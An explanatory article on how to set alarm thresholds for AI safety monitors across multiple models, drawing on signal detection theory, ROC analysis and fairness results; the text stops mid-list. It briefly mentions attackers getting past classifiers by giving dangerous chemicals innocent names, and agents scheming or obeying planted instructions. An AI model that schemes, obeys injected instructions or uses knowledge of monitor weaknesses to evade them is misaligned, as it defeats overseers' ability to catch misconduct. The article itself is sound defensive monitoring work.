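# Setting alarm thresholds for AI safety monitors across different models

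## What an alarm threshold does and what an alarm can mean

An AI safety monitor is a program that reads what another AI model receives, writes or does and assigns it a numerical suspicion score, which should rise with the likelihood of misuse or misconduct. When the score reaches a threshold that the operator set in advance, the monitor raises an alarm, or flag. An alarm may block a reply, halt the model's work, call in a more expensive monitor or queue the item for human review. The same score can trigger different responses at different thresholds. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a system at the networking company Cisco that might block at a threshold reached by 0.1% of harmless items, alert at one reached by 1% and escalate at one reached by 10%.

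Choosing an alarm threshold is harder with several models than with one, because the same monitor gives different models different scores for equally harmless work. Operators can adjust the threshold for each model, but some adjustments also hide the real differences in conduct that the alarms were meant to show.

### What monitors score, and how

A monitor can score an item as small as one user request or as large as a day's work by an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line or an email account. Items of intermediate size include single replies and reasoning traces, the text that many models write while they work towards an answer. Some monitors score an output while the model is still writing it. Those in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compute a score after each word fragment, reasoning step or conversational turn, and raise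 an alarm at the first score that crosses the threshold.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate depends on its unit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a harmless task with ten independent occasions for an alarm, each with a 5% chance of a false one. About 40% of such tasks will raise at least one false alarm, so "a 5% false-alarm rate" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the rate is per occasion or per task.

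A text classifier, one of three common kinds of monitor, is a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built at the AI developer Anthropic that read each reply together with the request that prompted it. Earlier classifiers read only the replies, and attackers got past them by having the model call dangerous chemicals by innocent names that were explained only in the request.

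A probe reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text, rather than the text itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages the sums over the length of the text. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes at Google DeepMind detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model did, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

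That prompted language model is an example of the third kind, the language-model reviewer, which is a general-purpose model given a transcript and instructions on what to look for. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, gave their reviewers complete agent runs, with the agent's private reasoning removed, and asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They found that this scale worked much better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to stay rare. A yes-or-no verdict gives the operator no threshold to adjust, and some numerical scores leave little more room for adjustment. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a monitor that reasons before it answers and puts 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one.

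Developers often chain the kinds of monitor together in a cascade. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has two thresholds. The system passes anything below the lower one, flags anything above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. With about 8% of items going to the language model, the pair made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. An alarm at an early stage of a cascade only triggers a closer look, so the operator can tolerate many more alarms there than at the final stage.

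### The rates behind an alarm

Suppose that model A produces 100,000 transcripts a week, of which 100 contain the misconduct the monitor is meant to find. The monitor flags 80 of those 100 and 1% of the harmless transcripts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 0.1%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad items that raise an alarm, here 80%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the complement, the miss rate, which would be 20% for model A. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all items that raise an alarm, here 1,079 out of 100,000, or 1.08%.

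Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be about bad items. For model A it is 80 out of 1,079, or 7.4%. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

precision = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

A monitor that clears 99% of harmless transcripts thus still sends its reviewers more than twelve false alarms for every true one. This can happen even with a good monitor, because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. Storf and colleagues expect the same problem in the search for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. They argue that because scheming should be rare, the false-positive rate decides whether a monitor is usable at all. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also stop taking them seriously, a problem known from hospitals as alarm fatigue.

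Precision depends on the traffic as much as on the monitor. If 1,000 of model A's transcripts were bad instead of 100, the same monitor at the same threshold would raise 800 true alarms and 990 false ones, and precision would rise to 45%. The false-positive rate would stay at 1% because, as Berlin points out, it depends only on the scores of harmless items.

To set a threshold, the operator needs a calibration set, a collection of items scored before the monitor goes into use. A threshold based on a false-positive rate requires a set of only harmless items, and a low rate requires a large set. Under Berlin's planning rule, an operator who aims for 0.1% and will accept anything between 0.075% and 0.125% needs about 64,000 harmless items. Few operators can be sure that every item in such a set is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues set some of their thresholds so that the system would refuse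 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. That is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate, because the collection may include harmful conversations. The two rates are nearly equal when bad items are very rare, as they are for model A, but the difference matters when one model misbehaves more than another.

### The ROC curve

If the operator lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more bad items and flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate, with one point for each threshold. Model A's monitor is set to the point with a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate.

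The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, the chance that a randomly picked bad item scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Researchers like the measure because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead an operator, who has to pick one. In Gao, a probe on an agent that had read planted instructions ranked the agent's attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had required at least 40 such cases beforehand, so the result is a warning but doesn't establish how such probes perform in general.

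One remedy is to count only the part of the curve that an operator could use. Storf and colleagues compare their monitors by the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 20%. That range still includes rates too high to be usable, since at 20% model A's monitor would raise nearly 20,000 false alarms a week.

### Why one raw threshold rarely suits several models

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) applied one text classifier, with its threshold fixed at 0.5, to legitimate email replies by two OpenAI models. The classifier measures how closely a reply resembles stored emails, on the theory that a reply that copies an email may be passing on a malicious instruction hidden in it. It flagged 70 of 192 replies from GPT-6 Luna and 98 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol. Nearly all the alarms came from tasks in which the user had asked for a quotation or the reuse of a template. On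 those tasks, the classifier flagged 68 of Luna's 96 replies and all 96 of Sol's. It flagged no ordinary acknowledgments from either model.

Sol was simply better at the job. It reproduced the requested quotation in full 47 times out of 48, and Luna did so 22 times. In a separate test with a planted instruction, Luna's replies passed it on to later agents in 19 of 72 trials, and Sol's never did. Anyone comparing the two models by their alarms on everyday work would have suspected Sol, even though Luna was the one that spread the planted instruction.

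Length also affects monitors, though not always in the same direction. *StepShield* (2026), a test of how early detectors notice a misbehaving agent, found that all four detectors did worse on longer runs. The language-model reviewer's score fell from 0.71 on runs of three to eight steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Kramár and colleagues found that one common type of probe raised too many alarms on long inputs. A model that takes more steps or calls more tools than its predecessor on the same task can raise or lower the alarm count without behaving any worse.

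The style of a text can also affect whether a monitor flags it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, with the same intent in each version. The text classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on replies from ten models rather than on user requests. For the original Llama Guard, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 10.5 percentage points on replies by Llama 2 and 49.4 on replies by a model called Solar, so the same score did not carry the same information about both models' replies.

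Probes have a further difficulty because their weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model. A probe cannot run on a model with a different number of activations. If the numbers match, the probe runs, but its scores may shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports what happened when probes and thresholds were kept fixed and the underlying model was replaced with a related version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC hardly changed, because a shift that raises all scores together preserves their ranking even as it pushes harmless items over the threshold. For model A, a false-positive rate of 15.12% would mean about 15,100 false alarms a week instead of 999.

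### Three meanings of an alarm

A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript wants to know how likely it is to be bad. If the reviewer knows only that the monitor raised an alarm, that probability is the precision, which is 7.4% for model A. Precision is an average over all flagged transcripts, and those with very high scores are usually more likely to be bad than those that barely crossed the threshold.

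Whoever sets the threshold needs to know the chance that an item exactly at the threshold is bad. Suppose a slightly lower threshold would flag another 100 harmless transcripts from model A and catch one more bad one. The precision of all alarms together would still be about 7%, but only about 1% of the added alarms would be correct. The operator needs the 1% figure to judge whether the added alarms are worth a reviewer's time. How high the chance at the threshold should be depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

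A calibrated score gives this chance directly, so 70% of the items that score 0.7 are bad. Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers and found that none was close to calibrated on average. The typical error was above 10 percentage points, and the classifiers tended to be overconfident. Calibration also holds only for a given base rate. On a test set in which half the items are bad, a calibrated score of 0.5 means that the evidence doesn't favor either answer. In model A's traffic, an item with the same evidence has only the base-rate chance of being bad, which is 0.1%.

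Managers, auditors and regulators tend to want a third thing from alarms, which is a count that shows whether a model's conduct has worsened or which of two models behaves worse. Suppose that model A's misconduct doubles, from 100 bad transcripts a week to 200. The monitor then raises 160 true alarms and 998 false ones, 1,158 in all, a rise of 7%. If conduct had not changed but the false-positive rate had drifted from 1% to 1.08%, the total would be almost the same. The doubling shows up far more clearly in the precision, which rises from 7.4% to 13.8%, but measuring precision requires someone to review the alarms and record which were true.

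### Four rules for several models

A single raw threshold flags every item whose score reaches the same number, whichever model produced it. The fixed-flag-rate rule sets a threshold for each model so that the monitor flags the same share of every model's traffic. The fixed-false-positive rule also sets a threshold for each model, but equalizes the share of harmless traffic flagged instead. The fixed-risk rule flags any item whose probability of being bad passes a set value, which is the same for every model.

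## Choosing a threshold from costs, base rates and the ROC curve

The fixed-risk rule comes from decision theory and follows from the single aim of minimizing the total expected cost of false alarms and misses. The mathematics began in the 1950s as a way to detect electronic signals such as radar echoes. David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in their 1966 textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Medical researchers then used it to decide how suspicious a test result must be before a doctor acts on it.

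### From expected cost to a likelihood ratio

Take a single transcript, and let q be the probability that it is bad, given its suspicion score. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the operator flags the transcript, the expected cost is (1 − q)·F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − q. If the operator lets it pass, the expected cost is q·M. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

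q·M > (1 − q)·F, or equivalently q / (1 − q) > F / M.

The fraction q / (1 − q) is the odds that the transcript is bad. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every transcript with odds above 1 to 100, which is a probability above 1 in 101.

Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, give each of the four possible outcomes its own cost. F is then the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of correctly letting a harmless item pass, and M is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a true alarm. The subtraction matters because reviewers spend time on true alarms too. If every review costs 1 unit and an unnoticed bad transcript does 101 units of harm, F is 1 and M is 100. The costs need not be financial. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* counts medical, psychological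 and social harms as costs, along with lost opportunities.

Few monitors report q directly, since their scores are seldom calibrated. The operator can calculate it from the base rate b and the likelihood ratio L, which is how often bad items get a given score divided by how often harmless items get it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the idea with invented figures for eye pressure. A reading of 30 is about twice as common in eyes with glaucoma as in normal eyes, so its likelihood ratio is 2. A reading of 20 is half as common, so its ratio is 1/2. Bayes' rule combines the two quantities:

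q / (1 − q) = b / (1 − b) × L.

Putting this into the earlier inequality gives the rule for a monitor's score. Flag the item when

L > (1 − b) / b × F / M.

The rule is equivalent to a single threshold on the score as long as the likelihood ratio L increases with the score. Otherwise, the operator should apply the threshold to L itself.

The two factors on the right often move the threshold in opposite directions. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of airport baggage screening, where the cost of missing a bomb lowers the threshold and the rarity of bombs raises it. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a plastic-explosives detector that would have caught 95% of explosives and flagged 5% of harmless bags, raising about 5 million false alarms for every true one. Those figures imply about 95 million harmless bags for each bag with explosives. Even if a missed bomb were as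 bad as a million false alarms, a bag would need a likelihood ratio of about 95 to justify an alarm, and the average among flagged bags was only 19.

### The best point on the ROC curve

The likelihood ratio L at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. If the operator lowers the threshold by a tiny step, the detection rate d rises by the share of bad items whose scores lie within the step, and the false-positive rate f rises by the share of harmless items whose scores lie there. The slope is the first increase divided by the second, which is L.

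Metz and colleagues reach the best threshold from this side, by minimizing the average cost of a decision. Leaving out costs that no threshold can change, the average cost per item is

b·(1 − d)·M + (1 − b)·f·F.

A small increase in detection, Δd, saves b·Δd·M, and the accompanying increase in false positives, Δf, costs (1 − b)·Δf·F. Lowering the threshold pays until the two amounts are equal, which happens where

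Δd / Δf = (1 − b) / b × F / M.

The likelihood ratio has to exceed this value, so the two derivations give the same threshold. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

ROC curves are steep at the lower left, where the true and false positive rates are both small, and flatten towards the upper right. When the base rate is low, the threshold should sit on a steep part of the curve, which keeps false positives few even if it means many misses. The practical reason, according to Metz (1979) in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, is that patients and hospitals bear the burden of following up false positives. The curve doesn't show which point to choose, so Zweig and Campbell (1993), in *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots*, separate a test's accuracy, which the curve describes, from its usefulness in practice.

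The best point on the ROC curve can move a long way when the base rate changes, as it does for HIV blood tests. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the cutoffs when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and did not change them when doctors began using the tests for diagnosis. The estimated number of infections per 100,000 people ranged from 30 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If costs were the same for both groups, the slope at the best point would be about 3,000 for the donors and nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

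The cutoffs also differed between manufacturers. Of two about equally accurate tests, one had 17% false positives and 95% detection, and the other had 5% and 92%. The first test's laxer cutoff would produce about 12,000 more false positives per 100,000 low-risk donors and detect about one more infection. It would produce 6,600 more false positives per 100,000 clinic visitors but detect 1,350 more infections, which might well be worth it.

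### Two models with different base rates

Model A, from the earlier example, has a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose that the same monitor is also used on model B, whose base rate is 1%, and that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms for both models. For both, harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad scores follow one with a mean of 3.17 and the same standard deviation. The monitor is good, with an AUROC of about 0.99.

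For two normal distributions with equal spread, a score s has the likelihood ratio exp(D·s − D²/2), where D is the distance between the means. If K is the likelihood ratio that the rule requires, solving for s gives the formula in Landy:

threshold = D/2 + ln(K)/D.

Model A produces 999 harmless transcripts for every bad one, so K is 999 × 1/100, or 9.99. The threshold is 1.585 + 2.30/3.17, or 2.31. About 1.0% of harmless scores and 80% of bad scores lie above it. Model B produces 99 harmless transcripts for every bad one, so K is 0.99 and the threshold is 1.58. At that threshold, 5.7% of harmless scores and 94% of bad scores trigger the alarm.

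The formula uses the logarithm of K, so the threshold shifts from the base rate and the costs add. Model A's base rate raises the threshold by 2.18, and the high cost of a miss lowers it by 1.45. For model B, the two shifts almost cancel, so the threshold is near the midpoint between the two distributions.

The thresholds differ, but an item at either one has the same 1 in 101 chance of being bad. Model A's starting odds of 1 to 999, multiplied by 9.99, give odds of 1 to 100. Model B's starting odds of 1 to 99, multiplied by 0.99, give the same result.

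This equality holds even if the two models have different score distributions. If a third model's harmless and bad scores were all one point higher than model A's, its best threshold would also be one point higher, and the risk there would still be 1 in 101. A model whose misconduct was harder to spot would have a lower ROC curve and different best rates, but the same risk at its best threshold. Metz warns that a medical test's ROC curve can depend on the mix of early and advanced cases, although it does not depend on how common the disease is. An operator therefore needs each model's score distributions as well as its base rate.

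With more than two possible responses, there is more than one threshold. In medicine, the treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces its medical use to a 1975 article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of a further test. The doctor then does nothing below a lower threshold, treats without testing above a higher one, and tests in between.

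Cascades in AI monitoring have the same form. Suppose a review always reaches the right verdict and carries a loss of 1, while missing a bad transcript carries a loss of 101 and automatically blocking a harmless one carries a loss of 20. If q is the probability that a transcript is bad, reviewing it is better than letting it pass when q exceeds 1/101. Blocking it without review is better than reviewing it when q exceeds 95%, because (1 − q) × 20 is then less than 1.

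### What other criteria assume

Many operators choose thresholds without stating any costs or base rates, but each of their criteria implies something about both.

The simplest rule is to make as many correct decisions as possible. This treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, so the monitor flags only items that are more likely bad than not. When bad items are rare, such a monitor is close to useless. Metz and colleagues point out that if 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor who declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99.9% of model A's transcripts.

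Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950, is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. It weights the two rates equally, so it is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* describes the index as suited to cases in which the two kinds of error are about equally serious. For choosing a threshold, that advice holds only if bad and harmless items are equally common.

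Model A produces 999 harmless transcripts for every bad one, so a one-point rise in its false positive rate adds 999 times as many errors as a one-point rise in its miss rate. Weighting the two rates equally therefore treats one miss as equivalent to 999 false alarms for model A, but only 99 for model B. Smits (2010) makes the general objection in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that the implied cost ratio changes with the prevalence of the disease, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Estimating the optimal threshold for a diagnostic biomarker* describes a generalized index that weights the two rates by prevalence and by the benefits and costs of the decisions. This index leads back to the rule derived above.

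The Neyman–Pearson criterion maximizes the detection rate while keeping false positives within a fixed limit. Applying it doesn't require knowing the base rate or the cost of a miss. Swets and colleagues recommend it when people can specify the highest false-positive rate they will tolerate. Gao defines the objective for AI monitors this way. Gao also offers a weighted difference of benefits and costs as an alternative, but uses the false-positive limit because the experiments did not measure costs.

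An operator still needs data to enforce a false-alarm budget. Under Gao's method, an operator who wants 95% confidence of keeping false alarms to 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set any threshold. For a budget of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. One of Gao's tests had 23 cases, too few even for a 10% budget, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao also notes that meeting an overall budget doesn't keep false alarms low for every kind of task. Some kinds can have far more than the average, and an operator who wants to prevent that has to set a separate limit for each.

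Decision curve analysis starts from the risk at which someone would act, and uses it to put true and false alarms on one scale. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains, a patient should have the procedure when the risk exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. For such a threshold probability t, the net benefit is

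TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms among n items. With t at 1 in 101, each false alarm cancels one hundredth of a true one. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. Flagging all of model A's 100,000 weekly transcripts catches 100 bad ones, but the 99,900 false alarms count as 999, so the result is −899.

The table applies each criterion to model A and shows the net benefit when a miss really does cost 100 false alarms.

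| Aim | Threshold | False positives | Detection | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Net benefit per 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 2.31 | 1.0% | 80% | 100 | 70 |
| Highest Youden's index | 1.59 | 5.6% | 94% | 999 | 38 |
| Most correct decisions | 3.76 | 0.008% | 28% | 1 | 28 |
| Most detection within a 0.1% false-positive budget | 3.09 | 0.1% | 53% | 8.5 | 52 |

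The threshold chosen by Youden's index catches the most misconduct, but it raises about 60 false alarms for every true one. The 0.1% budget does fairly well here, and would be optimal if a miss were 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. For model B, the same budget would be optimal only if a miss were less bad than a false alarm. An operator who gives both models this budget acts as if model B's misconduct mattered about a tenth as much as the other model's.

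### When reviewers are scarce

So far we have assumed that each false alarm has a fixed cost, but in practice the limit may be the number of alarms that reviewers can read. Suppose models A and B each produce 100,000 transcripts a week and one team reviews them both. At the thresholds above, the team would receive about 7,700 alarms a week but could read only 2,000 of them.

To find as many bad transcripts as possible, an operator should rank all 200,000 by their probability of being bad and send the top 2,000 for review, whichever model they came from. If another selection leaves out a transcript with a 20% chance of being bad and includes one with a 2% chance, swapping them takes no extra review time and raises the expected number of finds by 0.18. A selection is therefore the best possible only if every transcript in it is at least as likely to be bad as every transcript left out.

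Equal quotas violate this condition. If the team reads the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts from each model, it finds about 79 of model A's 100 bad transcripts and 675 of model B's 1,000. The last transcript it reads from model A has a 1.1% chance of being bad, and the last from model B has a 27% chance. If the team instead ranks all the transcripts by risk, it reads about 170 from model A and 1,830 from model B. It then finds 55 bad transcripts from model A and 804 from model B, a total of 859 instead of 754.

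The limit on reviews raises the risk at which a transcript is reviewed from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 11 for both models. One additional review would therefore have about a 1 in 11 chance of finding a bad transcript. With 101 units of harm at stake, the expected harm it prevented would be about nine times the burden of the review. If the budget allows, the operator should keep adding reviewers until this threshold falls to 1 in 101.

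Ranking by risk misses more of model A's misconduct than equal quotas would. If a miss from model A does more harm than one from model B, the operator should rank by probability multiplied by harm. Ranking also depends on accurate probabilities. If the operator overestimates one model's risk, its cases will displace other models' cases in the queue.

### When the base rate and the cost of a miss are uncertain

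The main objection to this method is that nobody knows the inputs. Misconduct by AI models is rare and may be hidden, so estimates of its base rate are rough, even where developers audit random samples. The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate because it can range from a few wasted hours to a serious security breach. Medicine has the same difficulty valuing outcomes. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

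Metz and colleagues regard the choice of costs as perhaps the most fundamental problem of their approach. They answer that clinicians make such judgments every day, since every decision to act or not implies one. A fixed threshold also implies a judgment about costs, as the table shows. An operator who would not defend the claim that a miss is only 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm has a reason to move the threshold.

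People may also find it easier to judge a trade-off than to put a number on the harm from each kind of error. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a way to derive thresholds from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harms. AI developers could similarly ask themselves how many harmless transcripts they would read to find one bad one. An answer of 100 corresponds to the 1 in 101 threshold. Developers have no similar shortcut for the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) discuss how far scientists' values should affect the amount of evidence they demand, and argue from signal detection theory that this amount can't be set without base-rate information.

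Where exact values are missing, a range may be enough. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, and if one monitor has the higher net benefit throughout the plausible range, the exact costs don't affect the choice. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* (Talluri and Shete, 2016) describes the difficulty that remains when two curves cross within that range, so that each monitor is better for part of it.

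The same kind of check works for a single threshold. The total cost changes slowly near the best threshold. If an operator assumes a base rate of 0.1% for model A and the true rate is 0.3%, the total cost is only about 17% higher than at the best threshold. A tenfold error in the base rate roughly doubles the total cost, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Errors in the cost of a miss have nearly the same effect, because the rule depends on the odds of misconduct multiplied by that cost.

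Larger errors are plausible for the rarest and most serious misconduct. If only one in a million of model A's transcripts were bad and a miss were still 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would be 4.49 and the monitor would catch only 9% of bad transcripts. Knowing only that the base rate is between one in a million and one in a thousand therefore hardly narrows the choice of threshold, and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm may be just as uncertain.

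Ranking items for a shared pool of reviewers requires much less information. The number of reviews available determines the threshold, so the operator doesn't need to know the cost of a miss, as long as it is the same for every model. The operator doesn't need the absolute base rates either. If the estimated odds of misconduct are too low by the same factor for every model, every item's odds are too low by that factor and the order stays the same. The ranking depends only on how common misconduct is in one model relative to another, and on likelihood ratios that are correct for each model's own scores.

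## What each threshold rule keeps constant across models

Models A and B from the earlier examples differ only in conduct. Each produces 100,000 transcripts a week, and 100 of model A's are bad, compared with 1,000 of model B's. Models can also differ in ways unrelated to conduct, so we add model C, which behaves exactly like model A but writes in a style that raises all its scores by 0.5.

The table shows one week of alarms under each rule. The last column gives the chance that a transcript exactly at the threshold is bad. The raw threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless transcripts from models A and B.

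| Rule | Model | Threshold | Alarms | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision | Risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One raw threshold | A | 2.33 | 1,079 | 1.0% | 80% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| | B | 2.33 | 1,790 | 1.0% | 80% | 45% | 9.6% |
| | C | 2.33 | 3,480 | 3.4% | 91% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Fixed 1% flag rate | A | 2.36 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 79% | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| | B | 2.72 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 67% | 67% | 27% |
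| Fixed 1% false-positive rate | A | 2.33 | 1,079 | 1.0% | 80% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| | B | 2.33 | 1,790 | 1.0% | 80% | 45% | 9.6% |
| Fixed risk of 1 in 101 | A | 2.31 | 1,120 | 1.0% | 80% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| | B | 1.58 | 6,570 | 5.7% | 94% | 14% | 1.0% |

With one raw threshold, model C looks the worst of the three because it raises almost twice as many alarms as model B, although it misbehaves a tenth as often. The other three rules correct this by setting model C's threshold 0.5 above model A's, which gives models A and C identical results.

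The rules set different thresholds for model B. Its extra misconduct puts more transcripts at the top of the scale, so its highest-scoring 1% begins at 2.72 instead of 2.36. Under the fixed-flag-rate rule, a bad transcript from model B therefore needs a higher score to raise an alarm than one from model A, and the monitor misses about 325 of model B's bad transcripts each week. The fixed-risk rule lowers the threshold, because a middling score is more likely to indicate misconduct when it comes from a model that often misbehaves. The fixed-false-positive rule leaves the threshold unchanged, because it depends only on harmless work, which is the same for both models.

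### What the alarm counts reveal

The fixed-flag-rate rule produces 1,000 alarms for each model by design, so the number of alarms can't be used to compare their conduct. It would still be 1,000 if model B's misconduct doubled. Model B's worse conduct shows up in the precision, which is 67% for model B and 7.9% for model A. Measuring precision requires a review, but the review can be short. In a random sample of 20 alarms from each model, a reviewer would find about two true ones from model A and 13 from model B.

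The rule hides a change in a model's behavior only if the operator keeps reapplying it. If the operator set model A's threshold at 2.36 and left it there, and model A then began to misbehave as often as model B, weekly alarms would rise from 1,000 to about 1,700. An operator who recalculated the threshold every week would see no rise.

Under a fixed false-positive rate, the count does reflect conduct. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, as before,

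flag rate = f + b·(d − f).

Model A's flag rate is 0.079 percentage points above its false-positive rate, and model B's is 0.79 points above, reflecting the tenfold difference in how often they misbehave. But these small margins measure misconduct only if the false-positive rate really is 1%. Karne set thresholds for several monitors and model variants at the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of a similarly filtered set from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chats. A shift of that size in model A's harmless traffic would add at least 1,000 alarms a week, which is more than a tenfold increase in its misconduct would add.

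The fixed-risk rule produces the largest difference in alarms, with 6,570 for model B and 1,120 for model A. Part of this difference arises because the operator estimated that model B misbehaves more and lowered its threshold. If the operator mistakenly applied the same estimate to model A, the monitor would raise about 5,770 alarms on it even though its behavior had not changed. Again, only a review of the alarms would expose the mistake, by showing that 1.6% of them were true, compared with 14% for model B.

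### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Thresholds generally cannot give every model the same false-positive rate, detection rate and precision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why, using COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the paper proves that when these rates differ, equally precise ratings generally cannot also have the same false-positive and detection rates for both groups.

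Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no alarm. If p is the base rate, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate.

The identity holds because the number of true alarms is the detection rate times the number of bad items, and each true alarm comes with (1 − precision)/precision false alarms on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the number of harmless items gives the false-positive rate. For model B at the 1% false-positive rate, the identity gives 1/99 × 990/800 × 0.8 = 1%.

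If a monitor has the same precision and detection rate on two models, the ratio of its false-positive rates must equal the ratio of the models' base-rate odds. Those odds are 1 to 999 for model A and 1 to 99 for model B, so the false-positive rate would have to be about ten times as high on model B. Matching model A's 80% detection and 7.4% precision would mean flagging 10.1% of model B's harmless work. The monitor in the example detects 97% of bad transcripts at that false-positive rate, so the operator could match both figures only by making the monitor worse.

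The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a perfect classifier as the other exception, but a monitor that raises no false alarms is enough. For example, if it caught half of each model's bad transcripts and never flagged a harmless one, all three rates would match.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) reports that many predictive models come close to equality on all three measures if one allows a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. But the base rates of models A and B differ tenfold, and when bad items are rare, a small difference in false-positive rates can mean many more false alarms. Suppose a better monitor achieved 80% detection and 45% precision for both models. Its false-positive rates would be 0.1% for model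 A and 1.0% for model B, less than one percentage point apart, but reviewers would receive 99 false alarms a week from model A and 990 from model B.

If two models with different base rates had the same flag rate as well as the same false-positive rate (f) and detection rate (d), the formula for the flag rate would require d to equal f, so the monitor would flag harmless items as often as bad ones. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the general version for the features that a classifier uses. When base rates differ, removing all trace of group membership, both overall and within each outcome class, also removes everything that predicts the outcome. If an operator rescaled scores so that the models had the same overall, harmless and bad distributions, the scores would no longer distinguish bad items from harmless ones.

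A related theorem concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- harmless cases have the same average score in both groups;
- bad cases have the same average score in both groups.

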